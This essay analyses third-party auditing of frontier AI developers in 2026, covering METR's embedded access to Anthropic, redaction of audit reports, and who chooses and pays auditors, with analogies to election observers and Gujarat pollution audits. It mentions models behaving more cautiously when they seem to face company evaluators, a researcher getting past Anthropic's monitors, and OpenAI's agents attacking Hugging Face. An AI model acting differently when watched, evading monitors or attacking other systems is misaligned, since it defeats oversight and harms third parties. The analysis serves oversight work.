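The claim that architecture has little bearing on risk is weaker. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used information about architecture to argue that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Much of the case for monitoring depends on this limitation, which a future design could remove. Anthropic says it will share architectural details when they are highly relevant, but someone at Anthropic has to approve this explicitly, so the company decides when the auditor needs to know.

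METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what longer access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August, before the October announcement, until 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders could not have made this second estimate from the finished models, because it depends on how people inside the company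 work.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Accenture and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were at earlier stages in October.

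Anthropic chose what to exclude, but METR seems free to decide what to investigate in the rest. It is less clear who can end the arrangement. The METR team's enforceable contract may protect it for a time, but Anthropic stresses that it admits evaluators voluntarily. Unless the contract says otherwise, Anthropic could presumably decline to renew it.

No other developer had matched these terms by mid-October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk had both backed Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. But IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report of 19 October, says OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring them in. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says OpenAI was nonetheless expanding its work with outside evaluators, as was Anthropic.

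METR had already been given deep access to OpenAI when it helped to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It read thousands of logs and worked on a company-supplied laptop. An investigation like this can establish what went wrong in far more detail than a general assessment, but it covers only an event the company already knows about. An embedded evaluator might find problems before they become incidents.

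### What governments can ask for

Government testers in the United States and Britain act for a state but, like METR, depend on developers' cooperation. The American agreements of 2024 were voluntary. They provided for access to important models but gave the institute no power to demand it, and few details became public. The institutes could choose which abilities to test, but the developers still controlled the models. Either side could withdraw, although a company might hesitate to offend a government that buys its products or regulates it.

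The EU has more formal power than METR. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers are much closer to a bank supervisor's than anything METR has. The Commission may still need outside experts to interpret what it obtains, and METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

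Legislators can have less access to an AI developer's information than a non-profit does. A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment of its research. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December, but mentioned no penalty for a second refusal.

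### Auditors who become colleagues

The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks Amodei is extremely naive about what embedding requires. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Auditors mainly need access to people.

Chiodo is right that an auditor given a million documents needs someone to say which ones matter. A developer could frustrate an audit by handing over every document without explanation. Anthropic's terms partly address this problem, since staff may speak to METR much as they would to colleagues. But Chiodo overstates the point, because METR learned from a single document that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public.

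Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it doesn't understand. Six METR employees cannot cover every role at Anthropic, so the audit depends heavily on which risks they choose to examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

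It is harder to answer the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's warning about cultural capture, in which inspectors gradually adopt the outlook of the company they inspect. METR admits to something like it in the Frontier Risk Report, writing that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgements. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

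Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but METR mentions these omissions while explaining how its relationships with the companies affected its work. METR did most of that work without desks at the companies, so keeping auditors out of the office would not remove the pressure on an organisation that needs to be invited back, though friendships at work could well add to that pressure.

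One reply to Edwards is Cotra's point that outsiders can judge evaluators by the evidence they publish. This would expose a captured auditor only if enough of the evidence were published. Anthropic also hopes that there will eventually be several top-tier evaluators, each publishing its own analysis. If two teams with the same access reached very different conclusions, readers would at least know to ask why.

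A precaution against leaks may make capture harder to spot. Anthropic's terms separate the embedded team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the colleagues best able to notice the team becoming too lenient cannot see its evidence.

### Models that recognise the examiner

Even auditors with complete access to a model may get a misleading picture of how it behaves with other people. Transluce found the small shift toward caution with AI companies' employees by giving models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models' reasoning also tended to be longer and more critical with these users. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers did not really know how to solve the problem. It is harder to spot in newer models because their reasoning no longer reveals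 it.

A model could behave differently under examination without anyone at the company intending or knowing it. An honest developer that gave an auditor everything might therefore still help to produce a misleading report. Elections have no simple counterpart to this problem. Officials may behave better in front of an observer, but they choose to, and another official may expose them.

The finding is a particular problem for embedding, because an evaluator who works on Anthropic's computers and uses its internal tools may look to a model like an Anthropic employee, the kind of user who drew the more cautious answers. Chiodo would like auditors to sample what a model does when it does not "think" that anyone is looking. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this, because they may be able to read records of ordinary use that an outside tester would never see. Steinhardt doubts that having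 people check random samples is enough, since this does not let them anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both the records and tests designed to look like ordinary work.

### Whether the access will last

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders watch its training and safeguards, which exposes much more than lending them a finished model would. This counts against the simplest sceptical view. Sceptics can fairly reply that METR has no reported say over whether a model is released, and that Anthropic had a strong reason to impress people. IT之家 reports that the company was planning to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and devoted much of its investor presentation to safety.

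The need for investors' confidence can also support the hopeful view, because it gives a company a reason to have auditors and more to lose by throwing them out. The timing fits that view too, since Amodei proposed embedding auditors soon after the attack on Hugging Face. However, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and Anthropic was the first to open its offices. Anthropic looks more like a rival that saw an advantage in going first than a punished company giving in.

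If developers want the truth but keep it private, auditors' access should have expanded faster than publication. In Anthropic's top tier, the two expanded together, at least formally. How much this counts against that view depends on how the company uses its power to redact.

The accounting view does not easily explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, American companies under much the same law, had made such different offers by mid-October. Its supporters could answer that companies differ most where no rule applies, and that this is a reason to write one. The EU's power to demand access may eventually provide a better test of this view.

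The strongest evidence would be an auditor keeping its access after publishing a damaging report. METR has already published criticism. 春夏冬 notes that METR, in its October review of part of the August risk report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards. METR also doubted that the company's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. It did that work under older terms, and Anthropic did not block the review. But the review did not overturn Anthropic's main conclusion and is not known to have delayed a model. A far harder test would be evidence that Anthropic had broken a safety promise, or that a model already on sale was much more dangerous than the company had said.

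If Anthropic responded by narrowing METR's access, outsiders might find out, because METR keeps the right to state what access it received. This is a clear improvement on the silent exits in the spring.

It is also unknown how much a developer would lose by turning evaluators away. Apart from possible EU fines, the consequences appear to be small. Investors, recruits and government buyers could change this by favoring companies that let evaluators in. If they don't, a developer that no longer wants evaluators will have little reason to keep them.

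## Who decides what the public learns from an audit

METR's access to Anthropic helps the public only if METR can report what it learns. A developer's formal powers are a poor guide to how much of an audit the public gets to read. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October 2026 review of its risk report, which it could have blocked. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic could not block the assessment but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

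### How the terms have changed

METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could at least tell readers what had been cut. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions.

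Some companies had also required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR dropped that condition for its assessment of four companies in early 2026. The companies could still redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought it especially relevant, so a report that mentioned none could still have been redacted.

METR adopted a clearer rule on redactions in an account of its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October 2026. It can now disclose that a company redacted material and say whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings, but the company still decides what to remove.

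| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do | What readers learned about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact its own information | Only the redactions METR thought especially relevant |
| October review of Anthropic | Block the review, or redact any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing |
| November work on Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and which removals mattered to the conclusions |

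### The October review

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The October review dealt with misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave separate reasons for thinking this risk was low. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed given how it had trained and tested them. If a model were misaligned in some situations, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.

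Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the report's conclusion, but more because of the models' limited abilities than because of its arguments. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

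The public learned from that last criticism that the hidden evidence was less reassuring than the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their draft. They made small wording changes and improved some of their methodology in response to its comments.

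An unused veto can still affect a report, because an auditor who knows about it may soften the criticism while writing, and no statement about redactions would reveal this. The October criticisms are severe enough to make that unlikely here. Using the veto would also have been awkward for Anthropic, since METR (2026) had published a critical review of an earlier risk report in May, and people would have noticed if the next review never appeared. But the October review agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody knows whether the company would have let METR publish the opposite conclusion.

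The review was also fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did so before METR received employee-like access, so they had seen relatively few secrets that Anthropic might want to remove.

### The November work

METR saw far more during its eleven weeks of research for the November assessment, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measures from training. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

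METR published its main finding and some of the evidence for it. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The most important published measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

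This interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Someone with only the benchmark results could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR's estimate of about two also rested on evidence it could not show, and not everyone on its team agreed with the estimate.

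On the same day, METR published its review of the risk report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was low but questioned whether the models were still below the early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

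Anthropic could apparently have kept this comparison secret, since it had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed the comparison to be published even though the comparison made the company's public statement look overconfident.

Anthropic used its right to redact much more heavily on the main assessment. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The omitted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer can get from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

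METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, because readers have to rely on METR's summary of evidence that other experts might have interpreted differently.

METR's conclusion spread anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), based on an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,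 in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He highlighted METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop the acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on this point.

An audit's conclusion can influence people who trust the auditor even when they cannot see the evidence. It is much less useful to someone who suspects that METR is too close to Anthropic, or too quick to see danger, because that person cannot check whether the evidence supports it.

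### What silence and good news are worth

Control over publication changes what readers can infer from an audit, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 30 of every 100 developers pose a high risk, and that an audit flags 80 per cent of the high-risk developers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| | Unfavourable report | Favourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 24 | 6 | 30 |
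| Low risk | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

If auditors publish everything, their reports are very informative. The chance that a developer poses a high risk is 30 per cent before the audit. It falls to about 9 per cent after a favourable report (6 of 69 developers) and rises to about 77 per cent after an unfavourable one (24 of 31).

If every developer could veto publication and all of them blocked bad reports, the veto would achieve nothing as long as the public knew that an audit had taken place. Only developers with bad results would stay silent, so silence would also indicate a 77 per cent chance of high risk.

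The veto becomes useful to a developer when nobody knows who had an audit. Suppose that only half of 200 developers commission one, regardless of how risky they are. Of the 100 without an audit, 30 pose a high risk. Another 31 developers block an unfavourable report, and 24 of those pose a high risk. The public sees 131 silent developers, of which 54, or about 41 per cent, pose a high risk. A developer that blocks an alarming report therefore looks only a little riskier than one known to have had no audit, for which the figure is 30 per cent.

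Developers that expect a good result are probably more likely to commission an audit, which would make silence more suspicious. But in METR's assessment of four companies, a company could withdraw without anyone outside finding out. Announcing each audit when it starts would largely solve this problem. Anthropic did so in October, when it announced that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its results. If no report had followed, people would have asked why.

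A narrow scope makes a favourable report less informative, even if the auditor is honest and publishes everything. Suppose the auditor may examine only a few questions, and so detects 30 per cent of the high-risk developers instead of 80 per cent. The audit now passes 21 high-risk developers along with the same 63 low-risk ones, so a favourable report lowers the chance of high risk only from 30 to 25 per cent. An unfavourable report is still informative, because it raises the chance to about 56 per cent.

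Undisclosed redaction can be worse than withholding a report. Suppose there are 100 audits, and developers must allow every report to be published but may cut the alarming parts without saying so. All the reports then look favourable, and a reader learns nothing from any of them.

Telling readers which reports have cuts restores some of the information. Suppose that a third of the developers with favourable audits also redact something, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The chance is again about 9 per cent for a report without cuts, but about 48 per cent for one with cuts, because 31 developers are hiding an alarm and 23 are not. Those 23 now look much worse than they should. Some could clear themselves by redacting less. For the rest, it would help if the auditor could say that the missing material did not affect its conclusions, as METR's October policy allows.

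Anthropic's redactions in November differed from this example because METR could still publish its conclusions. Readers mainly lost the means to judge how accurate the audit was. The calculation assumes that everyone knows the audit catches 80 per cent of high-risk developers, but readers of the November assessment could not work out a similar figure for METR.

### Good reasons to redact

Some information, such as instructions for making a weapon, would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors could help an attacker or a future model that read it do the same. An auditor can usually say that the monitors failed, and roughly how badly, without explaining how to get past them.

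Trade secrets, the reason Anthropic gave for its November redactions, are a harder case. A rival that learned which research methods had worked might save months of experiments. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to redact them, and it is also a safety reason for anyone who shares Amodei's view that AI is advancing too fast.

The law can also require secrecy, since audit evidence may include customers' data, staff records, or advice from the company's lawyers. A company preparing to sell shares may have to be careful about releasing forecasts, although Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

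These reasons can be sincere and still keep the public from learning something it needs to know. Much of the information that would help a rival speed up its research would also show how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

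### Telling redaction from suppression

An embarrassing fact may also be a real trade secret, so the subject of a redaction does not show whether the redaction is legitimate. It is more useful to ask whether the developer could have protected the secret by removing less.

American courts already require companies to justify keeping parts of their filings secret. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), in a copyright case brought by authors, sets out the requirements. A party must list each passage it wants to keep secret, name the legitimate interest at stake, specify the injury that disclosure would cause, and explain why fewer redactions would not be enough. For pleadings and briefs, it must also file an unredacted copy so the judge can read the redacted passages.

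Anthropic does not have to persuade anyone in this way before it redacts a METR report. METR has sometimes done part of a judge's job on the company's own documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and checked Anthropic's reasons for five redactions one by one. Anthropic had said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR could not overrule the company, but a developer that expects this kind of check has less reason to call an embarrassing passage a trade secret.

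Counting redactions can miss evidence that the developer never included in the document. METR had no specific redactions to assess in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February report. But Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

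A developer can also stop an inquiry before there is anything to redact. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, and the public knows this only because METR disclosed it. If the safety share was small, the figure would have embarrassed the company and probably been of little use to a rival. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work, but the episode is still better evidence for the sceptics than the redactions are.

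A developer could often publish something less precise, such as a range instead of an exact figure, or a trend without naming the method behind it. It could also publish later, since an estimate of algorithmic progress that is valuable to competitors this year may be worth little once everyone has moved on to newer methods. Anthropic's commercial explanation would become much more credible if it released the missing evidence after a year or two, but it would need to give another reason if it refused indefinitely.

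A company could also show the evidence in confidence to someone who does not compete with it. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee that asked for the full assessment, accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it confidentially with Parliament. He also said that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

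Byrne's request is a fair but imperfect test of Anthropic's explanation. A committee of politicians might leak the report, and Anthropic may doubt that the committee could protect it as well as METR does. The company could address that concern by letting a few members or a technical adviser read the report in a secure room. If it rejected every such arrangement, the risk of helping competitors would no longer be a convincing explanation.

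### What the record supports

Anthropic let METR tell the public that the company's monitoring looked weaker in private than in public, and that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. The kinds of evidence Anthropic removed in November would plausibly have helped competitors. The simplest sceptical prediction, that developers will not let serious criticism appear, does not fit these cases. The sceptics' strongest remaining evidence is the dropped check on computing power and Anthropic's sole control over redactions.

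The hopeful view has some support, because outsiders learned things Anthropic had left out of its public report. But none of it was very damaging to Anthropic. White told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions of the November assessment, and the finding that AI was speeding up research supports Amodei's argument for slowing down. A company doesn't need much outside pressure to publish a finding that supports its chief executive's position. Showing that the hopeful view is right would require a case in which METR publishes something that Anthropic strongly disputes or that costs it money.

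The record best fits the view that developers want the truth but keep much of it private. METR's right to publish grew along with its access, but the share of its evidence that reached the public fell. Its October reviewers read one internal document and published their review without cuts. Its November team learned far more but had to withhold most of what it found most useful. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a frontier company's systems as well as the company does, but it could achieve this while the public still understands far less than either.

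That view's prediction that the private material will be largely embarrassing is still untested. METR's descriptions suggest that much of the material is commercially valuable, though it could be both. Someone with the full text would have to judge, and could report the answer without revealing secrets, for example by saying whether the missing evidence made the danger look greater or smaller than the published version did.

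Supporters of the accounting model can point out that no law or outside body decided what METR could publish. They would expect a rule like the court's to lead to fewer redactions, with better explanations. The record is not yet enough to test this, because METR did all of this work on terms Anthropic had agreed to voluntarily. A better test would compare the redactions a developer makes when it alone decides with those it makes when someone else can refuse them.

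Until then, outsiders depend on auditors to object to excessive redactions. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

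## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and how strong that reason is depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. The evidence from outside AI is stronger on this question than on access or publication, because researchers have run experiments or studies close to experiments.

### Why leaders who mean to cheat invite observers

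Foreign observers can watch an election only with the government's permission. Yet by 2006 they attended more than 80 per cent of the world's elections, and their hosts had included Robert Mugabe, Slobodan Milošević and Alberto Fujimori. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, explains how the invitations began with an economist's argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, so the owner of a good car looks for a way to prove its quality. Similarly, governments that sincerely wanted democracy began inviting observers to show that they deserved the foreign aid and recognition they hoped for.

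Governments that meant to cheat then copied them, because outsiders had begun to treat refusing observers as an admission of fraud. When Barack Obama expressed doubts about Iran's 2009 election, he cited the absence of international observers. Many leaders who plan to cheat therefore risk being caught by observers rather than look guilty by keeping them out. Hyde compares them to countries that pay for a credit rating they expect to be poor, since lenders trust a country with no rating even less.

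By the same logic, the first AI developers to admit demanding auditors are more likely to be sincere than those that do so once refusing has become embarrassing. An invitation also reveals less about a developer that can choose an auditor unlikely to find anything.

### What observers changed in Armenia

Hyde used Armenia's 2003 presidential election to test whether observers reduce fraud. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent observers to both rounds. Its mission gave each team a list of polling stations, planned only around travel and without information about how people there were likely to vote. This was close to random assignment, so the observers probably caused any large difference between observed and unobserved stations.

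In the first round the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, averaged about 54 per cent at stations without observers and 6 points less at stations with them. In the second round the gap was 2 points. His second-round share was also 4 points lower at stations observed only in the first round than at stations never observed, perhaps because local officials expected the observers to return. Kocharian won the runoff, but he had missed an outright win in the first round by about half a percentage point, so the observers may have forced the runoff, as Good Authority, a political science website, points out.

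Observers covered 70 per cent of stations in the capital but only 28 per cent in one region, so part of the gap could reflect where Kocharian was popular. Hyde's first-round estimate barely changed when she adjusted for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, where he did far better; it came to 5.5 points. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* also cautions that the observers' presence might have affected the vote indirectly, without preventing any fraud. It still seems most likely that the observers prevented fraud, given how much fraud there was.

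Even observers invited by a cheating government can make cheating harder where they look. It helped that the government did not choose which polling stations they visited. Hyde notes that observers who choose for themselves often pick places near their hotels, so a politician who expects this can cheat elsewhere. A developer that knew which tests an auditor always ran could likewise prepare for those and neglect the rest.

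The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argue that some regimes now rely more on manipulation before polling day, which observers are less likely to criticise (summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*). Schedler described this kind of substitution in Mexico.

### Observers who praise flawed elections

A government that feels obliged to have election observers can look for some who won't complain. Debre and Morgenbesser call this mock compliance, and describe how rulers in Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt used "shadow" observer groups to gain legitimacy from flawed elections. These groups may send only a few people, and only for polling day, and some groups have praised an election before the polls closed.

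In *Zombies Ahead*, Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) identified 141 organisations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. They classed a group as low-quality if it was neither willing nor able to report fraud. Low-quality groups attended about 23 per cent of elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020, when they were nearly as common as high-quality ones.

Both kinds of observers went to Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election. The OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, found the same election competitive, open and free in a 10-page report.

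Sunn Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that the least democratic governments invite the most friendly observers. Close ties to Russia, which sponsors friendly observer groups, were a better predictor, as was membership of a regional organisation made up mostly of autocracies. The supply of friendly observers therefore matters as well as the demand for them. If lenient AI auditors spread, it may be because somebody powerful set them up, so it is worth watching who founds new auditing bodies as well as who hires them.

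Friendly observers can help a government without convincing everybody. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) covers 328 elections with international observers, held between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. Its model predicts about 12 protests or other clashes in the month after an election that two observer groups both condemned, and about two when one group condemned the election and the other approved it.

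The model controlled for the quality of the election and for earlier unrest, but governments do not invite friendly observers at random, so some other difference between the countries could explain part of this decline. Similarly, in a survey experiment in Turkey, people who read conflicting verdicts had a higher opinion of the election and were less supportive of protest than people who read only criticism.

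In *Blaming the Refs*, Özkaraca and Pratt (2026) presented about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and roughly 200 current and former American foreign policy officials with an imaginary disputed election in Kenya. Criticism from observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. The government then replied by either attacking the observers' credibility or citing a friendly group. Neither reply improved the Kenyans' opinion overall, but both partly restored the Americans' confidence. Only the attacks caused a backlash in the policies the officials recommended.

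The legislators and corporate customers who read AI audits are more like those officials than like Kenyan voters, because they must act on events they did not see. A developer facing a harsh audit might therefore gain more by producing a second, more favorable audit than by insulting the first auditor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The plants studied hired and paid private firms to do it. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The usual price of an audit was lower than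 the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the others on the old one.

| | Old terms | New terms |
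|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | A second team, which repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year for auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks |

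Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old terms, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which kept the plant out of trouble and looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants under the new terms, where their incentives were different.

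About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, because an honest report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in which pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

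Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The results might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

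Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and bar auditors from auditing projects to which they have family or financial ties. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits that a company assigns itself, so companies may keep some control over who audits them and how the auditor is paid.

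### What could carry over to AI

A payment pool, in which every developer pays a fixed levy to a body that hires the auditors, would be the easiest reform for AI companies to adopt. No developer could then cut off an auditor's income after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at a few hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic.

Random assignment is harder for AI audits because there are so few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for fewer than 500 plants in the experiment's first year, whereas METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. Random assignment is pointless with only one candidate, but it matters mainly because it stops the company from choosing its own auditor. A government or pooled fund could do the same by choosing the auditor itself, even from only three or four groups.

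Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as AI auditors do. A fixed term of two or three years that the developer could not end early might protect an auditor almost as well as a lottery. But it would also give auditors more time to become friends with the developer's staff, which Edwards worried would happen with embedded evaluators.

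Repeat checks would work for anything a second team can measure again, such as a test score or whether a monitor catches a particular attack. They could not confirm an overall judgement about catastrophic risk, because nobody knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government could test an AI auditor this way by planting a fault in a copy of a model.

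The accuracy bonus is the riskiest part to copy. Where there is no planted fault or repeatable measurement to check the auditor against, the bonus would have to reward agreement with other experts, and auditors would learn to report what they expected the others to report.

### How evaluators earn their living

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the British and American institutes are government bodies.

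METR has therefore avoided the arrangement that corrupted Gujarat's audits, but it still depends on developers for access, which donors can't provide. A payment pool would do more for Accenture's independence than for METR's. METR would gain more from a right of access that developers couldn't withdraw. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it may hope to sell Anthropic other services. India's rules bar auditors from checking a project if the audit would cover their own earlier work, and a similar rule would make sense for consulting firms that audit AI.

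### The dispute over evaluators in September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies and the White House were arguing over who should check advanced AI. The White House favoured letting the industry police itself. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

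Some of the criticism concerned personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Other critics objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. SE Gyges criticized METR's closeness to Anthropic in the same month.

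A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community had always been small and people from frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models.

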